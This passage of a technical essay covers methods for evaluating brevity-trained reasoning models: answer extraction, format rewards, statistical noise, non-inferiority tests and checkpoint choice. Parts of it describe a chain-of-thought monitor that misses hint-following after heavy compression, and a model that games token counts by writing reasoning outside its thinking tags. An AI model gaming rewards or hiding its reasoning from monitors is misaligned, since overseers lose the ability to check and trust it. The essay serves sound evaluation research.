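| L1, 512-token budget | 69%, 24.6% | 68%, 30.6% | 68%, 21.5% |

An ordinary accuracy test would already have detected the problem with L1's tightest budget. The group-relative reward on Qwen3-4B is more worrying, because MATH-500 accuracy rose by a point while faithfulness fell by almost ten. On Qwen3-8B, the same reward shortened the reasoning by 65% and made it more faithful, so shortening isn't always harmful.

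Most of the loss came from models answering less consistently, since no explanation can make inconsistent answers predictable. Before training, Olmo3-7B based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on blood glucose. It answered yes for every patient with diabetic levels and no for 99% of the others. After L1 training with a 1,000-token budget, it answered yes in 91% of responses for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal ones. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. This change could easily go unnoticed in an accuracy score based on one answer per question, but sampling several responses per question would reveal it. The study has no accuracy-only control, so some of the inconsistency may come from the extra training itself.

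Monitorability was better preserved. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a cue that could sway the answer and tested whether a monitor could detect its influence from the reasoning alone. When the cue was the user's own opinion, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its starting model on a scale from 0 to 1, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The influence of misleading hints in medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour one answer, was harder to detect after heavy shortening. L1's 512-token budget lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B. The monitor classified 40% of the Qwen3-8B responses that followed the hint as having ignored it, compared with 6% before training.

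The size of these drops depended more on how much training had shortened the reasoning than on its final length. Olmo3-7B with L1's tightest budget wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B with the cut-off, yet scored 0.49 against 0.83. Someone who relies on monitoring should therefore test it again after heavy compression, even if the remaining reasoning still looks long. The reassuring results also don't extend to agents on long tasks, because even 32B models couldn't complete such tasks reliably enough for Lewis-Lim and colleagues to test for hidden objectives.

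## Format rewards and answer extraction

To grade a model's response automatically, a program called an answer extractor usually searches the text for the final answer, and another program compares that answer with the correct one. Many extractors look for `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command that draws a box around a result. If they don't find it, the response usually counts as wrong, even if its last sentence states the right answer.

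The extraction rate is the share of responses from which the extractor can read an answer. Every response that counts as correct is also readable, so

measured accuracy = extraction rate × accuracy among readable answers.

The extraction rate falls when the token limit cuts off a response or when a finished response has the answer in the wrong place. A format reward trains the model to put its answer where the extractor can find it, so it can raise the extraction rate while accuracy among extracted answers falls.

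Suppose a strict grader accepts only boxed answers, while a lenient one also accepts answers that the model states clearly in the text. Here are 1,000 responses from a hypothetical model before and after training with a format term.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in a box | 800 responses, 600 correct | 980 responses, 637 correct |
| Answer only in the text | 200 responses, 100 correct | 20 responses, 8 correct |
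| Strict score | 80% × 75% = 60.0% | 98% × 65% = 63.7% |
| Lenient score | 70.0% | 64.5% |

The strict score rises by 3.7 points even though the model answers 55 fewer questions correctly, so reporting only the strict score would hide that loss.

### The same answer in a new box

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of a published model's apparent improvement can come from answer formatting. One example is a question about a runner's average speed, taken from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended by saying that the correct answer was B, while a version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics put B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that accepts only boxed answers credited only the trained model.

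The measured improvement on 500 such questions depends on the answer extractor, even though the responses are the same and the model was instructed to box its answer.

| Where the extractor looks | Measured gain from training |
|---|---|
| Boxes only | +30.6 points |
| Boxes or clear statements in the text (Lyu's extractor) | +9.8 |
| Boxes, then any option letter in the text | +1.0 |
| A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

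Even 9.8 points is probably too high an estimate of the accuracy gain from training. That extractor failed to extract an answer from 56 of the base model's responses but only 7 of the trained model's. When language models graded the full responses to 80 of the questions, both models scored 90.0%.

For the main estimate, Lyu used four pairs of 7B models, each consisting of a base model and a version trained from it with reinforcement learning. They answered 500 questions from each of three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics: MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. One prompt asked for a boxed letter and the other added no request about format. Four extractors copied from public code graded the responses, and so did the new extractor, which applies the same rules to both models and counts a missing answer as wrong. If G is the gain measured by a public extractor and F the gain measured by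 the new one, then

format share = (G − F) / G.

In the example above, the format share for the box-only extractor is (30.6 − 9.8) / 30.6, or 68%. The main estimate pools 46 comparisons in which a public extractor showed a clear gain and the new extractor found an answer in at least half of each model's responses, at similar rates. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the new one, so 82% of the gain came from format. Among the responses in which the new extractor found an answer, the base models in these four pairs boxed 29.5% of their answers and the trained models boxed 66.9%.

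The estimate doesn't depend much on the details of the new extractor. The format share was 77% when two language models read a sample of the responses and a third settled disagreements, and 79% when the prompt asked for a box. But nearly all of the measured gain comes from extractors that look for a box first, and the share was only 56% for the extractor that also reads letters from the text. The share was 2.1% for a pair of 32B models, whose base model boxed 99.2% of its answers when asked to.

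On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both base and trained models boxed 96–97% of their readable answers, so the box-only extractors showed almost no format gain. Most brevity papers start from models that already box their answers and test them on mathematics, so their distortion is probably much smaller than 82%. The distortion is a greater risk when training starts from a base model or when a mathematics paper adds a multiple-choice test to show that the model kept its other skills.

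### When the answers can't be read

A small pilot with Llama-3.1-8B produced the opposite error. It compared a base model with its trained version on 50 questions from ARC-Challenge and 50 from MMLU, again using Lyu's extractor.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction rate | 80% | 53% |
| Accuracy among readable answers | 73.8% | 75.5% |
| Measured accuracy | 59% | 40% |

The trained model scored 19 points lower, entirely because training had moved its answers outside the places where the extractor searches. An extractor that reads only boxed answers showed no change, because it couldn't read either model's answers. Another showed a gain of 5 points. When it finds no box, it returns the whole response, and the grader compares only the first character, so a response that begins with the word "Answer" counts as choosing option A.

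Lyu concludes that the extraction rate collapsed but the model's ability did not. The collapse in extraction is clear, but the evidence about ability is weak. Accuracy among readable answers was 73.8% for the base model and 75.5% for the trained model, but these figures cover different sets of questions, 80 for the base model and 53 for the trained model. ARC-Challenge, which is generally easier for models than MMLU, supplied 56% of the base model's readable answers and 64% of the trained model's. A shift toward easier questions would raise accuracy among readable answers even if the model had become slightly worse.

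Depending on how many of the unread responses were correct, the base model had between 59 and 79 correct answers and the trained model between 40 and 87. The true change could therefore be anything from a loss of 39 points to a gain of 28.

Unreadable answers are also unlikely to be a random sample. In the main experiment, about 64% of the base models' readable answers were correct. When language models read the responses where the extractor had found no answer, they found a correct one in only 39%. A model that stopped answering hard questions would therefore look more accurate if only readable answers were counted, just as a low token limit can inflate accuracy among finished responses. Comparing both models on the questions where both gave a readable answer helps, but a better check is to have a person or another model read the responses that the extractor missed.

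That check also distinguishes an answer in the wrong place from a missing answer. In another pilot, training raised the extraction rate of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU from 54.8% to 75.8%, while accuracy among extracted answers hardly changed, from 55.8% to 56.7%. Measured accuracy rose by 12.4 points, mostly because the model more often stated an answer that the extractor could read. If the base model gave no answer in the cases where extraction failed, this change would be useful to users even if the model reasoned no better.

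### Starting scores that are too low

An extractor that misses many of the starting model's answers makes almost any training look effective. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers with official figures or standardised tests of the same models, and found that most of the papers reported much lower scores. In quite a few cases, even the trained model scored below what they considered the starting model's correct score. They suggest several causes, including answer formats, extraction, sampling settings, token limits and prompts without worked examples.

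Their first case is *Spurious Rewards*, which reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 28.8 points on MATH-500 when trained with correct rewards, 21.4 with random rewards and 16.4 with rewards for format alone. The paper reported a score of about 49% for the model before training, but the same model scored 64.3% on a standardised test. The format-trained model scored about 65%, so its gain would almost disappear if measured from 64.3%.

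This subtraction assumes that better grading would help only the starting model. A commenter on *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, a summary of the essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that better grading might add 15 points to every score and leave the gains intact. The essay's authors agreed that retesting all the models the same way would be ideal, but said that as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. They also pointed to two other papers that put the starting model at about 64%. The commenter settled on the milder conclusion that the seven papers provide too little evidence for their claims. That seems fair, since a low starting score makes a gain uncertain but doesn't show that it is zero.

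*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the reader's objection. It reports two sets of MATH-500 scores for the same starting model. The main results use greedy decoding, and a later comparison uses sampling.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Main results | Later comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| Trained with a correctness reward | 73.0% | 74.0% |
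| Trained with a format reward | 72.8% | 70.1% |

The starting model scores 10.9 points higher in the later comparison, while the trained models' scores change by less than 3 points. The gain from the format reward shrinks from 22.0 points to 8.4. The comparison is not exact because the trained models may come from separate runs, but it suggests that changing the test settings can help an untrained model far more than a trained one.

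A starting score below chance is a warning sign. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), the project that trained three of the four main models in *Same Answer, New Box*, reported that DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 22.7% on MMLU before training, below the 25% expected from guessing, and 45.5% after.

### Training on format and length alone

Xin and colleagues wanted to train models without an answer key. One of their rewards gives 1 for a correctly formatted response and 0 for any other, regardless of whether the answer is right. Another adds a length bonus that peaks at half the maximum length and falls on either side, so it can encourage a model to write more as well as less.

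They compared these rewards with an ordinary correctness reward. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023.

| Starting model | Before | Correctness | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with extra mathematics training | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
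| Mathstral 7B | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 13.7% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format reward matched the correctness reward for about 15 training steps, which brought roughly 85% of the total improvement, and then levelled off. With the length bonus, the model finished 3.8 points ahead of the one trained on correctness. However, each model gave only one response per question, and 2.2 points of that lead come from two AIME questions. The correctness reward did better on the 72B model, Llama and Mathstral, so the results don't show that rewarding format and length is generally better.

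Xin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly brings out knowledge the model already has. The starting 7B model scored 94.0% pass@64 on MATH-500 and the trained versions scored 94.0% to 94.4%, which fits this view.

Much of the improvement may come from the grader being able to extract more of the model's answers. DeepSeek-Math-7B went from 1.0% to 27.4% on MATH-500 when trained with a reward that did not depend on whether its answers were correct. A model built for mathematics could probably solve more than 1% of these problems before this training, so the grader had probably failed to extract most of its answers.

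The later comparison in the same paper also reports the share of well-formatted responses, which allows a rough estimate. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this share rose from 87.3% to 96.3% with the format reward and to 95.0% with the correctness reward. If badly formatted responses always counted as wrong, accuracy among the well-formatted ones rose from 70.7% to 72.8% with the format reward and to 77.9% with the correctness reward. Splitting the gains as for finished responses gives the following.

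| Reward | Total gain | From better formatting | From better answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 8.4 points | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Correctness | 12.3 points | 6.0 | 6.3 |

The two rewards improved formatting by similar amounts, but the correctness reward improved the answers much more. When Xin and colleagues trained the same model on fixed example solutions, the share of well-formatted responses rose to 88.7%, but accuracy fell from 61.7% to 51.3%.

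A paper that trains a base model with both a format term and a brevity term in the reward can therefore report a large accuracy gain even if the brevity term lowered accuracy. With the figures above, better formatting alone could hide a loss of about 6 points.

### How a format term can lower real accuracy

So far, the format term has only distorted the measurement. It can also damage the model if a well-formed wrong answer earns a reward. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, show why mathematically. Let a correct response earn α, a well-formed wrong one β, and anything else γ. Training then combines two pressures on the model's reasoning:

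- toward reasoning that leads to correct answers, with weight (α − β) × P(correct)
- toward reasoning that leads to well-formed answers, with weight (β − γ) × P(well formed)

Here P is the model's current probability of giving such an answer. Suppose correctness and format each earn 1 point, so that α = 2, β = 1 and γ = 0, and the model formats 80% of its responses properly. On a question it solves 60% of the time, correctness has a weight of 0.60 and format has a weight of 0.80. On a question it solves 2% of the time, the weights are 0.02 and 0.80, so format has 40 times the weight of correctness. The model is then likely to learn to format its answers to hard questions long before it learns to solve them. Making β negative does not help by itself, because only the differences between the three rewards matter.

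A format reward has little effect once nearly every response is well formed, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and so cancels any reward that all the responses in a group earn. A format reward is therefore riskier for a base model than for one that already follows the layout.

A small format bonus is not always safe either. Suppose all eight responses to a hard question are wrong, and seven of them are well formed. With a bonus of 0.1, standard GRPO gives each well-formed response an advantage of +0.38 and the malformed one −2.65. A bonus of 1 gives the same advantages, because standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that Arora and Zanette left out of their method.

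Experiments in *SimpleRL-Zoo* provide some support for these concerns. The paper compared a reward for correctness alone with one that gave −1 to any response in the wrong format. Many base models can't follow the required format at first, so the format penalty punished correct solutions along with wrong ones. Training favored formatting over correctness, and the model failed to learn to answer correctly and eventually collapsed.

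A format term can also discourage useful behaviour. *FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to answer questions about long videos by requesting more frames when needed. With a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward, the model quickly stopped making requests. A badly written request could lose the whole reward, while an immediate guess in the right layout reliably earned the format reward. The paper removed the term because requests had stopped, but it doesn't report how much the term reduced accuracy.

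*ATLAS* (2026) trained a model for visual reasoning and found that removing the format reward lowered its average accuracy on BLINK, a test of visual perception, from 51.3% to 50.0%. The paper attributes the drop to less reliable formatting of final answers. A lenient extractor might therefore recover some or all of the 1.3 points, so the result supports using the format reward to make answers easier to extract, but not to improve reasoning.

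Some projects use no separate format reward. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer inside answer tags and 0 otherwise, and the model quickly learned to use the tags. *InftyThink+* (2026) trains a model to reason in rounds, with a program building each new prompt from the last response. Bad formatting stops this process before the model can earn a reward for its answer, so the paper considers a separate format reward largely redundant. It also warns that such a reward could encourage the model to imitate the template superficially.

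An accuracy-only control therefore also faces format pressure, because it earns a reward only for answers that the training program can read. To isolate the effect of the format reward, researchers need to train the same model with and without it and grade both versions leniently.

### Reasoning outside the thinking tags

Layout can also distort token counts. If researchers count only the text inside the thinking tags, a model can appear to reason less by moving its reasoning elsewhere. Gao and colleagues found that a model using a hybrid method, which lets it choose between long reasoning and a direct answer, wrote long reasoning outside its thinking tags.

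The user still pays for all of that text, so counting only the tagged text overstates the saving, as do the versions of AES that leave out the final answer.

The same gap can affect training. If the brevity term counts only tagged tokens and the format term checks only that the tags are present, the model can earn both rewards with a short tagged passage followed by a long untagged solution. Researchers should count every generated token and report the split between tagged and untagged text if they want to study the reasoning separately.

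### Checking for a format effect

A paper that uses a format term should report:

- which extractor it used and where that extractor looks for an answer
- strict and lenient scores for the same responses
- the extraction rate of every model, including the starting model
- results from the same training without the format term

If the strict score holds steady while the lenient score falls, better formatting is probably offsetting a loss of accuracy. If the strict score rises but the lenient score doesn't, the apparent gain probably comes from better formatting.

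The lenient extractor needs checking too, because it can extract answers the model never gave. In one of Lyu's pilots, an extractor that fell back on loose patterns produced such answers for 10.0% of the base model's responses and 4.2% of the trained model's. Reading a sample of responses by hand would reveal these errors.

Except for the run without the format term, these checks need no further training and little computing power. The 192 test runs in *Same Answer, New Box* took about 30 GPU-hours to generate and can be regraded on a laptop. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish the individual responses behind their scores, which would let anyone regrade them with another extractor.

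## Repeated sampling and statistical noise

Regrading a fixed set of responses gives the same score every time, but a model that answers the questions again will usually score a little differently. Papers on brevity training often report accuracy changes of only one or two points, which can be smaller than this noise. The noise has three sources:

- **Sampled responses.** Chance affects how many of a model's responses are correct.
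- **Choice of questions.** Another 30 contest problems of the same kind might have suited the model better or worse.
- **Training runs.** The same recipe with a different random seed produces a somewhat different model.

### What more responses can fix

Let Q be the standard deviation of a model's solve rates across questions, and let S² be the average of p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate on a question. With N questions and k responses to each,

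variance of mean@k = (Q² + S²/k) / N.

Suppose a model solves AIME problems 50% of the time on average and Q is 0.4, because it nearly always solves some problems and almost never solves others. Then Q² is 0.16 and S² is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is the typical distance between the measured score and the model's true average on problems of this kind. For 30 problems, in percentage points:

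| Responses per question | Error from responses | Error from questions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

Increasing the number of responses per question from 16 to 64 takes four times the computation but barely changes the combined error. Halving the error due to the limited number of questions requires 120 questions instead of 30.

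The choice of questions doesn't matter if the claim is only about those 30 problems. But *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that most people care about the underlying ability, so they need to count both kinds of error.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* tested nine models 20 times each to measure how much their scores vary with the sampled responses. It reports a standard deviation between runs of 5 to 15 percentage points. But for independent responses to 30 questions, the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points, so the higher figures are probably gaps between the best and worst runs. The paper recommends at least ten runs on small tests such as AIME.

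Its results for L1's token-budget training show why the two kinds of error need separating. Over ten runs on AIME 2024, the distilled 1.5B model averaged 28.7% and one L1 version averaged 24.4%. The standard deviations between runs were 4.8 and 3.3 points, so the standard error of the difference between the averages is about 1.8 points. The 4.3-point drop is more than twice that, so L1 probably did worse on those 30 problems. On AIME 2025, however, both models averaged 22.3%, which more runs on the 2024 problems could not have revealed.

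More runs don't remove score differences caused by test conditions either. The same paper found that accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, shifted scores by up to 15 points. Researchers therefore need to test the original and the shortened model on the same hardware and software. The paper recommends tuning the temperature separately for each model, but researchers should do this on questions outside the test set, or they will favour temperatures that scored well by chance.

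### Comparing the models question by question

Testing both models on the same questions removes most of the error that comes from which questions were chosen. A hard set of questions lowers both scores, so the difference between them changes much less than either score does. Researchers therefore subtract one model's solve rate from the other's on each question, then calculate the standard error from those differences.

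Suppose the shortened model has the same Q and S² as the original, and the difference between their true solve rates has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions. On 30 problems, the standard error of the accuracy difference is then:

| Responses per question | Treating the scores as unrelated | Paired by question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 points | 8.0 points |
| 16 | 10.5 points | 2.7 points |
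| 64 | 10.4 points | 2.1 points |

Sampling more responses per question helps far more in a paired comparison of two models than in estimating a single score, because after pairing, most of the remaining error comes from random variation in the responses. Wang found this to be typical across many benchmarks and pairs of models. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant without pairing or averaging. Pairing alone reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over many responses reduced it to between 2 and 4.

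Many papers report only one response per question and no per-question results. Wang's rule of thumb for these is that the paired standard error is usually close to √(A(1 − A)/N), where A is the accuracy of either model and N is the number of questions. On MATH-500 at 90% accuracy, that is 1.3 points, so a change smaller than two standard errors, or about 2.6 points, could easily be due to chance. On a 30-question AIME at 50% accuracy, the same threshold is about 18 points.

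A paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a formula. A program draws N questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and keeps every response that both models gave to them. It then calculates the accuracy difference and repeats the process, usually thousands of times. The middle 95% of these differences form a 95% confidence interval. When a paper combines several benchmarks, the program should draw from each one separately so that the number of questions from each stays the same.

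### Differences between training runs

A paired bootstrap treats the two trained models as fixed. A different training seed could raise or lower accuracy on many questions at once, and averaging out that variation requires more training runs rather than more questions or responses.

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B three times with the correctness reward alone. The runs scored 25.1%, 24.3% and 26.0% on Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level test, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. If two methods each varied this much, the difference in score between one run of each would have a standard error of over a point from variation between training runs alone.

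Pairing runs by seed can help here too. Zhou also used the same three seeds to train with a method that keeps the model close to its starting point on questions it seldom solves. Its lead on the three seeds was 3.9, 3.9 and 3.7 points, a standard deviation of 0.12. With three runs, the 95% interval of 3.55 to 4.12 points is wide relative to that spread, but the improvement is clear. Brevity training may vary more, since some of its runs collapse.

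### Why "no significant drop" is weak evidence

Papers often claim that accuracy is unchanged because the drop was not statistically significant. A non-significant result means only that the measured drop was small compared with the noise.

Suppose brevity training lowers a model's true accuracy by 3 points, and researchers test it on the 30 problems above with 16 responses each. The standard error is 2.7 points, so a measured drop has to reach 5.2 points to count as significant. They would find a significant drop only about 20% of the time, or about 6% of the time with one response per problem. A noisier test is therefore more likely to miss a real loss and lead researchers to claim that accuracy did not fall.

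A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new method. Medical researchers use it to check that a cheaper or safer treatment is not much worse than the standard one. The steps are:

1. Before testing, choose the largest loss that would be acceptable, called the margin.
2. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the new model's accuracy minus the old model's.
3. Accept the new model only if the whole interval lies above minus the margin.

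With a margin of 1 point, an interval from −0.8 to +0.4 passes, and one from −3 to +2 is inconclusive. An interval from −0.8 to −0.2 also passes, even though the drop is statistically significant, because the loss is almost certainly smaller than the margin.

A small test can rarely show that a shortened model has lost less than 1 point of accuracy. In the 30-question example, the interval extends 5.2 points either side of the measured difference, so the shortened model would have to score at least 4.2 points higher than the original to meet that standard. If the two models were equally accurate, researchers would need nearly 1,700 such questions to have an 80% chance of meeting it.

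The margin should depend on how many tokens the user saves. A user may accept a 1-point loss in accuracy to halve their token use, but might not accept it for a 3% saving. Researchers also have to decide beforehand which tests to include and how to weight them, because otherwise they could pick whichever combination passes.

### A worked example

Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, report enough detail to apply this test. Their method, PCRS, builds on DECS, which penalises tokens written after the necessary part of the reasoning. PCRS uses a small classifier to label the role of each passage. It reduces the penalty by up to 10% on passages that work out the problem's constraints, and raises it by 10% on passages that repeat an earlier sentence exactly.

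They trained the distilled 1.5B model both ways and drew 16 responses to each of 1,379 questions from six benchmarks. Their token averages included correct, wrong and truncated responses. They calculated intervals from 10,000 paired bootstrap draws and reported results both with questions weighted equally and with benchmarks weighted equally.

PCRS reduced the mean length by 225 tokens (3.1%), from 7,188 to 6,963, with an interval of 175 to 275 tokens for the reduction. The 1-point margin applied to the accuracy results in the table is only illustrative, because Chen and colleagues set no margin in advance.

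| Questions | Change in accuracy | 95% interval | Loss below 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, questions weighted equally | −0.005 | −0.54 to +0.54 | Yes |
| All, benchmarks weighted equally | −0.23 | −1.32 to +0.84 | Unclear |
| MATH-500 | −0.06 | −0.74 to +0.61 | Yes |
| OlympiadBench | +0.56 | −0.28 to +1.40 | Yes |
| AMC 2023 | −1.09 | −4.69 to +2.34 | Unclear |
| AIME 2024 | +1.04 | −3.12 to +5.00 | Unclear |
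| AIME 2025 | −0.42 | −3.33 to +2.08 | Unclear |
| GPQA Diamond | −1.39 | −3.25 to +0.54 | Unclear |

The GPQA results are compatible with a loss of more than 3 points, even though every interval includes zero and "no significant drop on any benchmark" would be true. The result for all questions passes with a margin of 1 point but narrowly fails with a margin of 0.5 points, which may be more sensible for such a small token saving. This result mostly reflects MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, which supply 78% of the questions.

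DECS already has a length penalty, so the comparison leaves open how much accuracy both methods have lost relative to accuracy-only training.

The intervals also leave out differences between training runs, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Their description of the experiment mentions five pairs of training seeds, but the paired analysis has 88,256 responses, exactly 16 per question for each of four models, so each model seems to come from a single run. Differences between runs could matter here, because three variants of PCRS gave noticeably different lengths even though their weights differ from the default by at most 0.05. Mean length ranged from 6,963 tokens for the default to 7,155 for the longest variant, which saved only 33 tokens compared with DECS. Either the method is very sensitive to its weights or much of the saving is luck, and repeated training runs would show which.

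### When mean@k holds and pass@k falls

Mean@k can stay the same while pass@k falls, because a model may become more reliable on some questions and stop solving others. Wu and colleagues trained seven Qwen3 models with brevity rewards and tested them on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. For one of these models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, pass@8 fell by two problems while mean@8 was unchanged.

| Model | Mean@8 | Pass@8 | Problems solved in eight tries | Training step |
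|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.33% → 24.58% | 26.67% → 36.67% | 8 → 11 | 640 |
| 1.7B | 35.00% → 38.75% | 60.00% → 60.00% | 18 → 18 | 560 |
| 4B Instruct | 45.42% → 46.67% | 66.67% → 70.00% | 20 → 21 | 1,440 |
| 4B Thinking | 75.83% → 76.25% | 90.00% → 86.67% | 27 → 26 | 200 |
| 8B | 65.83% → 67.08% | 86.67% → 83.33% | 26 → 25 | 100 |
| 30B Instruct | 60.83% → 60.83% | 83.33% → 76.67% | 25 → 23 | 600 |
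| 30B Thinking | 84.17% → 86.25% | 96.67% → 96.67% | 29 → 29 | 120 |

Mean@8 doesn't fall for any of the seven models, while pass@8 rises for two, stays level for two and falls for three. The total number of problems solved across the seven models is 153 both before and after training, so the table shows no sign of a general loss of coverage (the share of questions a model can solve in repeated tries). The version of the table on Wu and colleagues' project page prints the size of each gain in pass@8 but doesn't mark the falls, which a reader could easily miss.

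Pass@8 is very noisy when it comes from only eight responses. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each of four problems on any one try, the number it solves at least once in eight tries will typically vary by about one from test to test, so two copies of the same model could easily differ by one or two problems. Yang checked 144 physics problems that a trained model had solved and its starting model had missed in all eight tries. Only 3.5% held up as real differences after further sampling or reading the responses. Drawing 64 or more responses per problem and estimating pass@8 from all of them would make the comparison much more reliable.

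### When coverage matters

Coverage matters when there is a way to identify the correct response. A programmer can run 16 candidate programs against a set of tests and keep one that passes, and a proof checker can do the same for proofs. Someone who reads only one answer doesn't benefit from the other 15. Coverage also matters for further reinforcement learning, because the correctness reward has nothing to reinforce on a question that the model never solves.

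Shorter responses leave room for more tries, so comparing coverage at equal token use is also useful. Chen and colleagues went through each model's responses in their original order until a token budget ran out. With 8,192 tokens per question, PCRS solved 55.6% of questions at least once and DECS solved 53.3%. With 65,536 tokens, they were almost level, at 80.4% and 80.5%. With all 16 responses, whatever their length, PCRS led by 1.6 points, with an interval of 0.4 to 2.8. Here coverage rose while single-response accuracy stayed the same, the reverse of what happened to Wu and colleagues' 30B Instruct model.

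Training for correctness alone can lower pass@k, so a drop isn't necessarily caused by the brevity term. In Zhou's three accuracy-only runs, average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. Zhou attributes the fall to how seldom the model samples rare solutions during training. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, a group of eight responses has only an 8% chance of containing a correct one. Meanwhile, updates from other questions make the model more likely to use its usual approach, and the rare solution can disappear.

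Zhou reports that the loss was concentrated on questions that the starting model solved in less than 10% of tries but usually solved at least once in 256. Pass@256 on these questions fell by 39 points. Zhou sorted the questions using separate responses, so regression to the mean doesn't explain the drop. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because it is hard to reconcile the paper's average of 654 lost questions in this group with its average of only 201 among all questions.

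Other evidence suggests that accuracy-only training often adds little coverage but does not always reduce it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained for correctness on 120 AIME problems. With one response per problem, the trained model scored 19.8% and the base model 10.3%, but with 256 responses both scored about 61.5%. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found no consistent loss of coverage up to pass@10, but ten responses are too few to show what happens to solutions that appear once in a hundred.

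To attribute a loss of coverage to brevity, then, researchers need pass@k for the accuracy-only control as well as for the starting model.

### Choosing the checkpoint

Researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and later choose one to report. The checkpoints in Wu and colleagues' table come from training steps ranging from 100 to 1,440. Wu and colleagues don't explain how they chose these steps in their account of the experiments, the appendix listing the training settings, or the project page. The steps may differ because some models need more training than others. But if they picked the steps using the AIME 2025 scores, the reported accuracy is probably too high.

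The bias can be as large as the changes in the table. With eight responses to each of 30 questions and the S² of 0.09 used above, random variation in the responses gives each score a standard error of 1.9 points. If ten checkpoints are equally good, the highest of their scores will be about 3 points too high on average. The reported gains in mean@8 for the five models from 4B Instruct to 30B Thinking are between 0 and 2.1 points. Selecting the best checkpoint could therefore make a small loss look like a gain, although there is no evidence that it did.

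There are several ways to avoid this:

- **Fix the step in advance.** Chen and colleagues report the final checkpoint, after 52 updates, for every version they trained.
- **Choose on other questions.** Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on a set of problems held back from the training data, and used none of their test benchmarks for the choice.
- **Average over neighbouring checkpoints.** In a comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Wang found that the difference was only 1.7 standard errors with one prediction per question. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

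Researchers should use the same rule to choose checkpoints for the control as for the other runs. Even then, the rule can favour one measure over another. In a single accuracy-only run, Zhou compared the checkpoint at step 300 with the final one at step 1,000. Both had a single-response accuracy (pass@1) of 25.0%, so a rule based on that measure would have treated them as equal, even though pass@256 was 70.2% at step 300 and 68.4% at the end.
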